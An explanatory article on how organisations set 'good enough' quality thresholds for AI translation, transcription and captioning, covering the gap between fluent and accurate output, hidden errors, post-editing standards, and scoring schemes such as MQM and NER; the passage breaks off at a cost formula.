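# Good-enough thresholds for deploying AI, and who sets them

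## Readable output, accurate output, and who decides what is enough

Organisations that use AI to translate, transcribe, summarise or answer questions have to decide, openly or by default, how good the output must be before people rely on it. "Good" can mean readable or accurate, and output can be one without the other. Suppose a pharmacy uses AI to translate a medicine leaflet into Spanish. The English original reads "Do not take on an empty stomach", but the translation, in flawless Spanish, reads "Take on an empty stomach." Some medicines do have to be taken on an empty stomach, so even a careful patient has no reason to doubt the instruction, and a pharmacist who knows no Spanish will not spot the mistake.

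The Spanish sentence has full comprehensibility, meaning that a reader can understand it without seeing the source. It also has the related quality of fluency, meaning that it reads naturally. But it lacks accuracy (also called fidelity or adequacy), because it does not say what the source says. The lost "not" is a hidden error, an accuracy error that a reader without the source cannot notice because the text reads well. It is also a critical error, since it could change what a person does and so harm their health, safety, finances or rights. Many errors are only one of the two. A wrong street name in a translated novel may stay hidden and hurt nobody, while a garbled dosage is critical but noticeable, so the patient can check with the pharmacist. Severity therefore depends on what the text is for. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) describes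 a scheme in which evaluators judge an error by whether the translation still serves its purpose and by the harm the error could cause.

Anyone who reads Spanish can judge from the output alone whether a Spanish translation is comprehensible. Judging its accuracy also requires the source, because accuracy is a relation between the two texts, as Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. They give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where the proposal could be either man's. A translation that makes it Mohan's may read well, perhaps better than the original. But if the target language could have kept the ambiguity, the translation has added a fact that is not in the source.

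The same split between readability and accuracy applies beyond translation. For a transcript, the source is the recording, and for a summary, it is the longer document. A public chatbot, such as one on a tax authority's website, has no single text to reproduce, so its accuracy depends on whether its answers match the official rules. In all four uses, the person at the end usually sees only the output. A doctor can check an AI transcript of her own consultation against memory, but the next doctor to open the file can't because they weren't there.

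### From intelligibility and fidelity to fluency and adequacy

The distinction between readable and accurate output goes back to the first serious audit of machine translation. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on research in the field. In its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee complained that the government was paying from $9 to $66 per thousand words for translations and had no reliable way to measure their quality. One committee member, the psychologist John B. Carroll, set out to develop a reliable measure.

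ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes Carroll's method, which rated intelligibility and fidelity on separate scales. The raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates with no Russian and 18 people who could read scientific Russian. Each rated 144 sentences, drawn from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book on cybernetics. They scored intelligibility without looking at the original. For fidelity, they first took what meaning they could from the translated sentence, then read the original (or, for the students, a carefully prepared English version) and scored how much it added to what they had understood. The more it added, the worse the translation. Raters were to give the worst score, a 9, whenever the original "completely changes or reverses the meaning" of the translation, as in the case of the lost "not".

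Carroll (1966) noted in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* that a translation could be perfectly intelligible and still contradict the original, but this hardly ever happened in his data. When averaged over sentences and raters, the scores for intelligibility and accuracy correlated almost perfectly, and only a few individual sentences did well on one scale and badly on the other. The best human translation averaged 8.30 out of 9 for intelligibility. The machine translations averaged between 4.73 and 5.72, where a 5 means that the reader gets the general idea only after considerable study.

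The correlation is not surprising given the quality of machine output at the time. One sample that ALPAC printed has "onion/bow" in a list of plant seeds, because the Russian word can mean either and the program printed both for the reader to choose from. Bad English was then a reasonable sign of a bad translation, but it is a much less useful one now because current systems write fluently even when they get the meaning wrong.

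Later researchers kept the pair but mostly renamed it adequacy and fluency. Popović (2021), in *On nature and causes of observed MT errors*, lists human evaluation methods from ALPAC to the present and finds that they all rest on adequacy, comprehensibility, fluency or some mix of these. For one dataset she analysed, of English user reviews that ten systems had translated into Croatian and Serbian, annotators had to look at the source when marking accuracy errors but were forbidden to look at it when marking comprehension errors.

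Terms vary, which can mislead a buyer. *Evaluating MT Systems* (Sangal, 2022) uses "comprehensibility" for whether a reader can understand a translation both correctly and easily, so accuracy is part of it. A vendor who reports high comprehensibility in this sense is claiming much more than one who means only that people could follow the text.

### "Good enough" as a grade

Translation companies made "good enough" an explicit grade when they set prices for different levels of quality. The cheapest option is raw machine translation, which no one checks before delivery. The alternative is post-editing, in which a person compares the machine translation with the source and corrects it. Companies sell post-editing at two main levels, light and full.

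In its 2010 guidelines, the Translation Automation User Society (TAUS), an industry association, distinguished "good enough" quality from publishable quality. A good-enough text may be clumsy and grammatically imperfect, but it must be accurate. *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* (Nunziatini and Marg, 2020), written from inside Welocalize, a large translation company, compares the main sets of guidelines. It reports that under the TAUS rules, a post-editor working at the lower level should aim for a semantically correct translation and make sure that no information has been accidentally added or left out, but need not make corrections for style alone.

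The international standard on post-editing, ISO 18587, is harder to interpret. It defines light post-editing, in the text reproduced by Slovenia's standards institute SIST (2017), as post-editing to obtain "a merely comprehensible text", with no attempt to match human translation. By that definition alone, the pharmacy's Spanish leaflet would pass, since it is entirely comprehensible. But clause 4.1 gives the purpose of post-editing in general as checking the output's "accuracy and comprehensibility", and the ISO guidance on light post-editing that Nunziatini and Marg tabulate has the same rule as TAUS against additions and omissions. The two grades are therefore closer than their headline wording suggests, and a buyer who knows only the phrase "merely comprehensible" will misunderstand what a light post-editor should do.

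The standard's requirements cover only full post-editing. Light post-editing is described in an annex marked "informative", which in ISO's usage means advice. The standard also leaves out the translation systems themselves, on the grounds that the technology was changing too fast and that a standard might stifle innovation or go unread by developers. Its provisions apply once a person starts work on the machine's output, so they don't cover raw machine translation, which no one edits.

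Specialists have found the grades unclear in practice. O'Brien (2022) asks what "merely comprehensible" means and how anyone would measure it, and doubts that a post-editor can work without trying at all to produce something comparable to human translation. Nunziatini and Marg report a more basic confusion among people who take "light" and "full" to describe the amount of editing, when the grades are supposed to describe the quality of the finished text. These people would say that Spanish needs light post-editing because the raw output is good, and that Finnish needs full post-editing because it is worse.

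ISO is revising the standard. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, an article for Britain's Association of Translation Companies, expected the new version in October 2026, but DIN (2026), the German standards body, was still taking public comments on the draft until 11 November. The draft covers "non-human translation", a term meant to include generative AI, and the scope on BSI's *BS ISO 18587* page no longer includes the word "full". Light post-editing is still in an informative annex, according to DIN's table of contents, next to a new annex of questions for deciding whether a text suits machine translation and post-editing. Crossley describes a shift towards risk assessment and towards the customer's specifications as the guide to which level applies, which gives the buyer more of the decision.

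### Acceptance thresholds

An acceptance threshold is the measured level of quality at which someone decides to allow a system's use. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) describes how professional translation applies one. A qualified rater counts the errors in a translation or a sample of it, weights them by type and severity, and passes the translation as fit for purpose if the total does not exceed a given limit. Many organisations that adopt AI tools never write down such a limit. They have a threshold only in the loose sense that somebody looked at some output and found it acceptable, and they can't say what it is because nobody measured anything.

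A low threshold can be sensible. ALPAC held that quality "must be adequate to the needs of the requester", and that polishing a translation for a handful of readers wastes time and money. The committee considered it even more wasteful to supply a poor translation to someone who needs an archival text. Way (2018), in *Quality expectations of machine translation*, also rejects a single gold standard and ties the quality a translation needs to its use and its expected "shelf-life". For example, an employee may want the gist of an internal email in Portuguese. She knows that a machine translated it, she can ask the sender if something looks odd, and the message will not matter by next week. There may also be no realistic alternative. *Acceptability of machine-translated content* identifies material that previously went untranslated because of the cost as a good candidate for machine translation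 alone.

A dosage instruction differs on all these points. The patient may not know that a machine produced the text, has no sender to ask, and may follow the same leaflet for years. An average score is a poor guide here because one reversed instruction barely lowers the score of an otherwise excellent leaflet.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on translating the ancient Greek physician Galen. Under one rule, a translation passed if its overall quality score was 87 or more. Under a stricter rule, a single critical error failed a translation, whatever its score. The choice of rule changed the result for six translations of one of the two Galen texts, which passed under the first rule and failed under the second. A classicist looking for passages worth reading closely might reasonably prefer the first rule, while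 anyone planning to act on the medical content would want the second.

### Who can set the bar

Developers, buyers, professions and regulators can all set an acceptance threshold. So in principle can readers.

The developer sets a threshold by releasing a system, having chosen which tests to run and which results to accept. Way points out that developers who keep working to improve their systems implicitly accept that the present quality falls short for some uses. A buyer needs to know which uses those are but may not be told. In self-attestation, a vendor declares that its product meets a requirement and the buyer accepts this without independent proof, in effect adopting the vendor's threshold.

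Buyers are in the best position to know what the text is for. At Welocalize, Nunziatini and Marg have clients choose which categories of error they can accept, and how many major and minor errors in each. The limits are generous for user-generated content and much stricter for marketing copy. But they also say that the person in charge at the client is often not an expert in translation quality and may be unsure which level of service would meet the need. Many clients still specify a process, such as translation followed by a second person's review, instead of a level of quality. Non-experts can also compare prices. ALPAC conceded in 1966 that cost was in many cases the only measure the government could sensibly use.

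Professions set thresholds through documents like ISO 18587 and the TAUS guidelines, and through their own views of what a competent practitioner may sign off. These thresholds reflect expertise that buyers lack, but an organisation that never hires a translator can ignore them. A regulator or legislature can bind such organisations with a minimum standard, meaning an acceptance threshold or a compulsory check that law, regulation or contract imposes. A large buyer can also impose one on its suppliers by contract.

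Readers bear the consequences when the leaflet is wrong, but they usually have no say in the threshold. They judge the translation from the output. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites research in which users treat fluency as a shortcut for overall quality, and the Spanish leaflet is very fluent. People who distrust a translation often try back-translation, running the text back into the original language to see whether the meaning survives. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that experts still dispute how sound this is. It might well expose the missing "not" to the pharmacist, who has the English leaflet to compare, but the patient would get back "Take on an empty stomach", in good English, and have nothing to compare it with.

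## Errors that a readable text hides

A person reading a translation without the source can notice a mistake when the text stops making sense or clashes with something they already know. Hidden errors usually cause neither problem, because they swap one plausible statement for another. The table below lists the main types. Two of the examples are real machine output. The mummy, from a translated film review, is reported in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output* (Popović, 2020), and the missile programme, from a Dutch translation, is reported in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026). The rest are illustrations.

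| Type of error | Source | Translation (shown in English) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Take one tablet a day. Stop if you become pregnant. | Take one tablet a day. |
| Lost negation | The tap water is not safe to drink. | The tap water is safe to drink. |
| Changed number | Apply by 13 May. | Apply by 30 May. |
| Changed name | Go to St Mary's Hospital. | Go to St Mark's Hospital. |
| Reversed relation | The tenant owes the landlord £200. | The landlord owes the tenant £200. |
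| Wrong sense of a word | the mummy's ghost | the mother's ghost |
| Invented content | its nuclear and ballistic missile program | North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile program |

An omission leaves no gap on the page, so nothing shows the reader that a second sentence about pregnancy is missing. The sentence in the pharmacy's leaflet is still grammatical without its "not". Wrong numbers and names are easy to miss because little else in a sentence depends on them. An applicant who reads "30 May" has no reason to doubt the date until the office turns her away.

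Readers can sometimes catch a wrong word sense from context. Someone who knows the film is set among Egyptian tombs might wonder about the mother's ghost. But Popović's annotators could see the whole review, and the phrase still passed as comprehensible.

Invented content in translations used to be easier to spot. Older neural systems tended to repeat a word endlessly or lapse into nonsense, according to Vasileva and Sim, who work for the commercial translation provider Language Weaver. Large language models (LLMs) sometimes add a couple of words that fit perfectly. In one Dutch translation, the added words name the country that a missile programme belongs to. The addition may be true, but the original sentence did not name the country. The company's own software for predicting translation quality missed some of these additions. Some additions are legitimate, though. A translator may spell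 out an acronym, and Gain and colleagues point out that a language with grammatical gender can force a translator to specify a person's gender where the English leaves it open.

### How many errors readers miss

Popović wanted to know how many accuracy errors a reader would accept without noticing. In January 2020 she ran English film and product reviews through the online translators of Google, Bing and Amazon, which gave her 222 reviews in Croatian and Serbian, totaling nearly 20,000 words. Her annotators were researchers and students in computational linguistics, all native speakers of the target language and fluent in English. They first read only the translation, marking anything they could not understand as a major problem and anything understandable but badly written as a minor one. About two weeks later they compared the translations with the English and marked every passage that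 meant something different as a major accuracy error.

These major accuracy errors covered 9.9% of the words. On the first reading, the annotators had marked 30% of those words as fully comprehensible, 25% as almost comprehensible, and only 45% as incomprehensible.

Omissions were even harder to notice. Annotators found about 70% of the omissions they marked only when they had the source. This figure probably understates the problem, because the total includes false alarms, where a reader thought something was missing and nothing was. Readers without the source missed nearly nine in ten of the real omissions.

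To get a sense of scale, suppose that a system makes 40 major errors in 1,000 sentences, never more than one per sentence, and that Popović's percentages apply. Then 12 of the errors read perfectly, 10 read almost perfectly and 18 are visibly broken. A manager who looks only for broken sentences will find the 18, get someone to fix them and conclude that the text is clean, when it still has 22 major errors. A fussier manager who queries every slightly odd phrase will still let 12 through. She will also waste a lot of time, since about four in five of the words that Popović's annotators found merely awkward had no major accuracy problem. (Popović counted words and not errors, so the conversion is rough.)

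A readability check also rejects correct text. About a third of the words that annotators had found incomprehensible had the right meaning. Often, a nearby mistake had made the whole sentence confusing.

Popović found no recognisable types of hidden error that reviewers could look out for. Ambiguous words accounted for 24% of the fully hidden errors and 27% of the incomprehensible ones.

Her percentages describe three systems from early 2020, one genre and two closely related languages, so they are not an estimate for today's models. Her annotators also knew English, which may have helped them guess what the original said. Her method is now more useful than her numbers, because reading the translation first without the source and then with it directly measures what a reader would miss.

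### What happens when people rely on the text

Unlike annotators, most readers are not looking for mistakes, and some act on what they read. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) mentions a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

Martindale and Carpuat's own study was a pilot survey on trust. The 89 people whose answers they analysed each read five machine translations of news passages and rated their trust in the system. After each translation, they saw a human translation of the same passage. The groups differed only in the fourth machine translation, which was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but misleading for the last. The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one had no significant effect compared with the good one, even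 after people had seen the correct version. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether people had understood the human translation, so some may have failed to notice that the two disagreed, rather than noticed and forgiven the error. They also tested only one misleading passage.

The museum experiment in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* builds on this pilot and tests whether errors lead people to make worse decisions. The 452 participants were visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. They had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a message from her in Spanish with an English translation, rated the translation, chose which of two photographs matched the message, and rated their confidence. They then found out whether they had chosen correctly.

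The first and last translations were always correct. The two in the middle contained errors, and the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three conditions:

- fluency errors that did not affect the choice of photograph, such as "the children's bros in the library room" (for "books");
- accuracy errors that did not affect the choice;
- accuracy errors that pointed to the wrong photograph.

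Some mistranslations appeared in both accuracy conditions, with only the photographs changed. One Spanish message said that there were several small screens, but the translation read "There were several girls in glasses." The error was harmless when the right photograph showed a globe of screens displaying women in glasses, but harmful when the right photograph showed a set of framed screens and the wrong one showed a girl in glasses.

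Visitors noticed different errors depending on how much Spanish they knew. The 36 with high proficiency noticed all three kinds. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but neither kind of accuracy error. The 63 with no Spanish rated faulty translations much like correct ones, even those with fluency errors, although English speakers had spotted the same faults in earlier checks of the material.

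Decisions suffered in the same way. When the translation pointed to the wrong photograph, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the right one significantly less often, while those with high proficiency did as well as before. The type of error had no significant effect on anyone's confidence, so people misled by a bad translation felt about as sure as people with a good one.

Visitors who lost points because of an error were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English. Comparing helped only those who knew Spanish well, so showing readers the source text does little to protect those who can't read it. Visitors who lost points were also slightly less willing to use the translator again than those whose accuracy errors had been harmless (an average of 2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). But they knew they were wrong because the researchers had told them, and a patient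 who follows a mistranslated leaflet may never find out.

The stakes in the museum were very low. People who volunteer for a language experiment may also read translations more carefully than most, so the experiment probably overstates how carefully the public reads them.

### Why the smoother version may be the less accurate one

Readability may still be useful evidence of accuracy, despite Popović's results. Whether a more readable translation is likely to be more accurate depends on what one compares it with.

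Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, analysed human ratings from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where researchers test systems against each other. Across all the ratings, accuracy and fluency rose together, with a correlation of 0.39, but among different translations of the same sentence they usually moved in opposite directions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A likely reason for it is that easy sentences tend to get translations that are good in both respects and hard sentences tend to get translations that are bad in both, which produces a positive correlation overall.

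For a given sentence, the translator has to choose between imperfect options. The most natural of three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book" uses *gab* ("gave"). It scored 25 out of 25 for fluency but 23 for accuracy, because giving is less exact than issuing. Another version uses the exact verb, but in a tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing. It scored 23 for fluency and 25 for accuracy.

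Lim and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Write *x* for the source sentence and *y* for a candidate translation. By Bayes' rule,

*p(y|x)* ∝ *p(x|y)* × *p(y)*

The left side, *p(y|x)*, is the probability of the translation given the source. On the right, *p(x|y)* is the probability of the source given the translation. It stands for accuracy because it is low if the translation has lost information. The other factor, *p(y)*, is the probability of the translation as a sentence in the target language, and stands for fluency. If a translator has narrowed the choice to a few candidates with about the same high *p(y|x)*, the product on the right is roughly constant across them, so a candidate with a higher *p(y)* must have a lower *p(x|y)*.

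The theory fits human judgement only loosely. The sentences with the strongest trade-off in the model's probabilities were not the ones with the strongest trade-off in human ratings. A second collection, of translations by learners, again showed the trade-off within sentences but not the positive correlation across the collection.

A system that writes well is probably more accurate than one that writes gibberish. But when a buyer compares two decent translations of the same leaflet, the smoother one may well be less accurate. The loss in accuracy will often be as small as the difference between "gave" and "issued", but the buyer can't tell from the output whether it is.

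### Error rates of current systems

Current translation systems make few serious errors on ordinary text in widely used languages. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere trained a translation model. After the first round of training, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without major errors, and the developers had to filter out easy texts so that it would have something left to learn from. However, an automatic judge assessed the translations, and it may have missed some major errors.

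Human evaluators also struggle to find texts that are hard enough. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation that used news articles, social media posts and speech chosen for their difficulty. Professional translators compared the output with the source and marked each error as minor or major. The numbers below are averages per segment, typically a passage of about 100 words or more. They cover all the translations that people assessed, including those from weak systems, so the best systems did better than these averages.

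| From English into | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Italian | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Estonian | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The differences between languages are large, though different annotators worked on each one and some may have been stricter than others. The best system overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them, so a buyer should not assume that human translation is free of errors. Even the leading system in each language often scored below 90 out of 100 on individual segments.

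Speech got the lowest scores, probably because of mistakes in the automatic transcripts that systems could work from. If a system accurately translates a misheard word, the translation is wrong but matches the transcript, so a checker would need the recording to find the error.

Errors are much more common in languages with little training data. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five LLMs on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a closely related language of north-eastern Bangladesh. Annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction and found invented or inconsistent content in about 13% to 17% of the output. The lower rates came from prompts that included guidance on the dialect.

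*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) looked at LLM translations of crisis and medical text into English. Invented output was common for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, especially in medical conversations. In many cases, the models made up the translation of the entire set of conversations. Some of the output was random, racist or violent, which a nurse would at least find suspicious. But some was on topic and still unrelated to what the source said. If a patient described a headache and the translation said stomach pain, the English would look normal. The analysis was preliminary and gives no overall rate of invented output.

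Some evaluation scores are of little use to a buyer. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, the best system for translating English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, scored 9.8 out of 100, while the human translation scored 9.6. The annotators also agreed very little with one another. It is hard to judge from these results how bad the machine translations were, so an organisation with Maasai-speaking clients would have to find out for itself.

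### Do better models hide more of their errors?

One worry is that as models improve, they make fewer errors but a larger share of those errors is hidden. The available evidence suggests that models do make fewer errors in widely used languages, since organisers and developers now have to search for texts difficult enough to test them.

The second half is plausible, but no one seems to have measured it for current models. The best evidence comes from the switch to neural translation systems, which began around 2016. The older statistical systems assembled translations from fragments of earlier texts. Martindale and Carpuat found fluent but misleading translations in 0.99% of the 2016 WMT output. Popović cites a 2019 follow-up by Martindale, Carpuat and others, which found that neural systems produced such translations much more often than statistical systems did. This finding doesn't show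 what share of all errors these translations made up.

Vasileva and Sim describe a similar change with the move to LLMs, from obvious babble to small, plausible additions. They found 22 additions in 197 segments translated from English into Italian, but this is not an error rate, because they assembled the set to study the problem. They also have no comparable count for an older system.

The latest WMT ratings cannot answer this question. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators marked 561,481 errors in the 2026 evaluation, of which 49.1% were major. The released data do not include error types, so nobody can use them to separate a reversed instruction from an unreadable sentence. Error types alone would not be enough, because some accuracy errors are also incomprehensible, and annotators who can see the source can't report what they would have missed without it. To settle the question,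 someone would have to repeat Popović's two readings on the same texts, with output from both older and current systems.

Even if better systems hide a larger share of their errors, readers are not necessarily worse off. Suppose a better system makes 10 major errors in 1,000 sentences instead of 40, and 8 of them are hidden instead of 22. The hidden share rises from 55% to 80%. But among sentences that look fine, the error rate falls from 2.2% (22 in 982) to 0.8% (8 in 998), so a reader who trusts them is safer. A manager who checks quality by reading only the output is worse off. She used to find 18 of the 40 errors and now finds 2 of the 10, and because almost nothing looks broken, she has less reason to ask for a comparison with the source.

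## How accuracy is measured and a threshold chosen

Comparing output with its source produces a list of errors. To set an acceptance threshold, an organisation has to turn that list into a number. The common measures differ mainly in how much weight they give serious errors.

### Transcripts and captions

The simplest measure for a transcript is the word error rate. A checker compares the transcript with the recording, counts the wrong words (*S*, for substitutions), missing words (*D*, deletions) and added words (*I*, insertions), and divides the total by the number of words spoken (*W*):

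word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *W*

If a doctor says "Do not take on an empty stomach" and the transcript omits "not", the word error rate is 1/7, or 14%. The rate is the same if the transcript omits "an", a harmless error. The University of Melbourne lists this equal weighting as a weakness in its comparison of accuracy measures. It also warns that the rate is not a true percentage. If a speaker says "Yes" and the transcript reads "Yes we can", the rate is 200%.

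Word-for-word measures also penalise useful editing. In a Canadian project that began in 2012, only 19% of the live-captioned programmes reached 95% on a word-for-word test. Broadcasters objected that the test punished captioners who condensed fast speech so that viewers could read it. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen (2025), in *Fit for What Purpose?*, describe the alternative, the NER model, which allows for good editing and weights errors by severity:

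NER score = (*N* − *E* − *R*) / *N* × 100

*N* is the number of words in the captions. *E* is the deduction for editing errors, such as a harmful omission, and *R* is the deduction for recognition errors, such as a misheard word. A minor error adds 0.25 to the deduction, a standard error 0.5 and a serious error 1. The usual pass mark of 98% came from tests with viewers, and some regulators now use it.

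If 1,000 words of captions contain 10 serious errors and 20 standard ones, each group results in a 10-point deduction, so the captions score exactly 98% and pass. Captions whose only errors were 80 missing commas would get the same score.

Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen define a serious error in the NER model as one that introduces misleading but credible information. Romero-Fresco and Fresno (2023), in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, similarly define it as a new, credible and incorrect meaning. Text that merely confuses the viewer is a standard error. Serious errors are therefore hidden from viewers, and these captions contain ten of them in about five and a half minutes of speech (at 180 words a minute).

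Real captions usually have a milder mix of errors. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen tested Lexi, an automatic captioning system from the company AI-Media, and found that 89.2% of its errors in English were minor, 10% standard and 0.8% serious. With that mix, captions scoring exactly 98% would have about 71 errors per 1,000 words, and a serious one roughly every ten minutes. Viewers can't tell from the score alone what mix of errors the captions contain.

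An average can also exaggerate a difference. In 2020, Romero-Fresco and Fresno compared stenographers with two automatic systems on the same three ten-minute clips. The stenographers averaged 99.1%, while the automatic systems clearly failed with 96.3%. But 4% of the stenographers' 307 errors were serious, against 1% of the systems' 1,295, so each group made about a dozen serious errors. The percentages are rounded, so the true counts could differ by several. The automatic captions confused viewers far more often, but they may not have misled them more often. Both automatic systems are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any weighted average.

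The result also depends on what the assessor counts. Lexi's captions of a primary-school science lesson scored 99.01%, which the model's users call very good. When Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen also counted mistakes about who was speaking, the score dropped to 97.9%, which is a fail.

### Translations

For translations, the best-known scheme for weighting errors by type and severity is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out the standard calculation:

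MQM score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

By default, MQM assigns 1 penalty point to a minor error, 5 to a major error and 25 to a critical error, and users can give extra weight to the types of error that matter more to them. An error also counts as critical if it makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or could seriously damage a reputation.

The customer sets the pass mark. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might require 99.5, which allows 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, while a buyer of technical help written by users for other users might accept 97.2, which allows 28. A 1,000-word leaflet that is perfect except for a missing "not" scores 97.5, so it fails the legal standard but passes the other. A 5,000-word booklet with the same single error scores 99.5 and passes both. Many schemes therefore use the stricter rule from the Galen test,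 under which a single critical error is a fail.

The weights vary. Under the MQM default, one critical error counts as much as 25 minor ones. *LQM* (2026), an adaptation of MQM that also divides the penalty by the word count, keeps that ratio. The European Parliament uses 30 to 1, and *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 10 to 1. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which adapted MQM for research, dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on the context, so a buyer who looks up research results may find no count of critical errors. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, points out that even a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and trivial elsewhere. But a buyer knows the context of its own leaflets, so it can define which errors would be critical in them.

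Raw scores bunch together just below 100, so some companies spread them over a scale that is easier to read. If a company sets the pass mark at 85 for every kind of text but allows fewer errors in legal texts, a translation with 5 penalty points per 1,000 words might score 85 as a legal text and about 97 as technical help. A buyer therefore can't tell much from a score of 97 without knowing how many errors the vendor allows for that kind of text.

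Sample length also complicates scoring. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. Under a proportional rule, a seven-page sample could contain several such errors and still pass, but the evaluators wanted to fail it at three or four. Scores for very short samples are also unreliable because evaluators disagree about individual errors. Lommel and colleagues say a stable score needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words.

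### Automatic quality estimation

Human evaluation is slow, so many companies use quality estimation, in which software scores a translation without a human translation to compare it with. They usually use the scores to decide which passages a person should check. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) explains how to test such software. Someone checks a sample by hand, then counts the faulty passages the software missed and the correct passages it flagged. A stricter cut-off score reduces the misses but creates more false alarms.

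Garland and Berger tested several tools on translations from 2023. They measured the chance that a tool would give a faulty passage a worse score than a correct one, where guessing would achieve 50%. For Chinese into English, the best tool reached 81% on the output of the weakest of three translation systems but only 72% on that of the strongest. Garland and Berger suggest that better systems make subtler errors, which are harder to detect. This fits the experience of Vasileva and Sim, whose company's software missed some of the small additions that LLMs make. Lommel and colleagues consider automatic scores for single sentences too unreliable to use. That seems too strong given the 2023 results, since a tool that is right 72% of the time can help decide what to check first, although it can't show that the passages it leaves unflagged are safe.

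To choose the cut-off, Garland and Berger weight each kind of mistake by how much harm it does. In their example, one passage in six is faulty, and missing a faulty passage is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Of every 600 passages, 100 are faulty and 500 are correct. Flagging another 1% of the correct passages adds 5 false alarms, or 5 units of harm. Catching another 1% of the faulty ones prevents 10 units. The company should therefore keep flagging more passages as long as each additional 1% of correct passages flagged comes with at least another 0.5% of the faulty ones. Garland and Berger call this an approximation because some missed errors do far more harm than others.

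### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Chatbots and systems that sort cases into categories often come with a simpler figure, the percentage of answers that are right. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that an app can detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If 2 in every 1,000 users have melanoma, a program that told every user they did not have it would miss every case and still be right 99.8% of the time.

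The EU AI Act requires some systems to be appropriately accurate. One paper on the Act argues that whether a system counts as accurate depends on four choices, each of them partly a value judgement.

The developer starts by choosing metrics. For a system that screens for melanoma, the percentage of right answers gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless referral. Recall, the share of melanomas that the system finds, reflects only misses, while precision, the share of flagged patients who have melanoma, reflects only false alarms. A developer could also weight the two errors, but would then have to say how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed melanoma. Some philosophers deny that a death can be weighed against a health service's efficiency.

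Most developers care about more than one metric and have to balance them. A common way is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Suppose that two apps each screen a group that includes 100 people with melanoma:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 95% |
| Melanomas missed | 5 | 40 |
| Healthy people referred | about 63 | about 3 |
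| F1 score | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The scores are equal, but most patients would want App A. Reporting precision and recall separately shows the difference, though somebody must still decide how low each may go. Captions raise the same issue. In tests that Romero-Fresco and Fresno ran in 2018, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher overall than Google's (96% against 95.5%), but Google's made fewer standard and serious errors.

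The next choice is what data to measure on. An app that works well on average may work badly for a group with few images in the test, such as black women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that developers need a very large dataset for the test to reflect sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once, and without one must choose which characteristics to reflect accurately. Choosing which groups to check separately is a value judgement, although it is a factual question whether a test set includes enough black women. For translation, the obvious groups are languages, since an average over Japanese and Icelandic would hide the much higher rate of major errors in Icelandic.

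Finally, someone has to set the threshold, which depends on what the system will do. If the app replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform the dermatologist. A lower standard may be enough if the app only supplements visits to a family doctor or helps decide whom the dermatologist sees first. They also mention the argument that AI should meet a higher standard than people because patients may find its decisions harder to contest.

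A developer who reports only a single percentage has made all four choices on the buyer's behalf.

### When a check is worth its cost

Putting a price on errors makes some of these judgements explicit. Suppose that an organisation is deciding whether to have a person compare each machine-translated document with its source before publication. The check is worth paying for when

*d* × *p* × *H* > *r*

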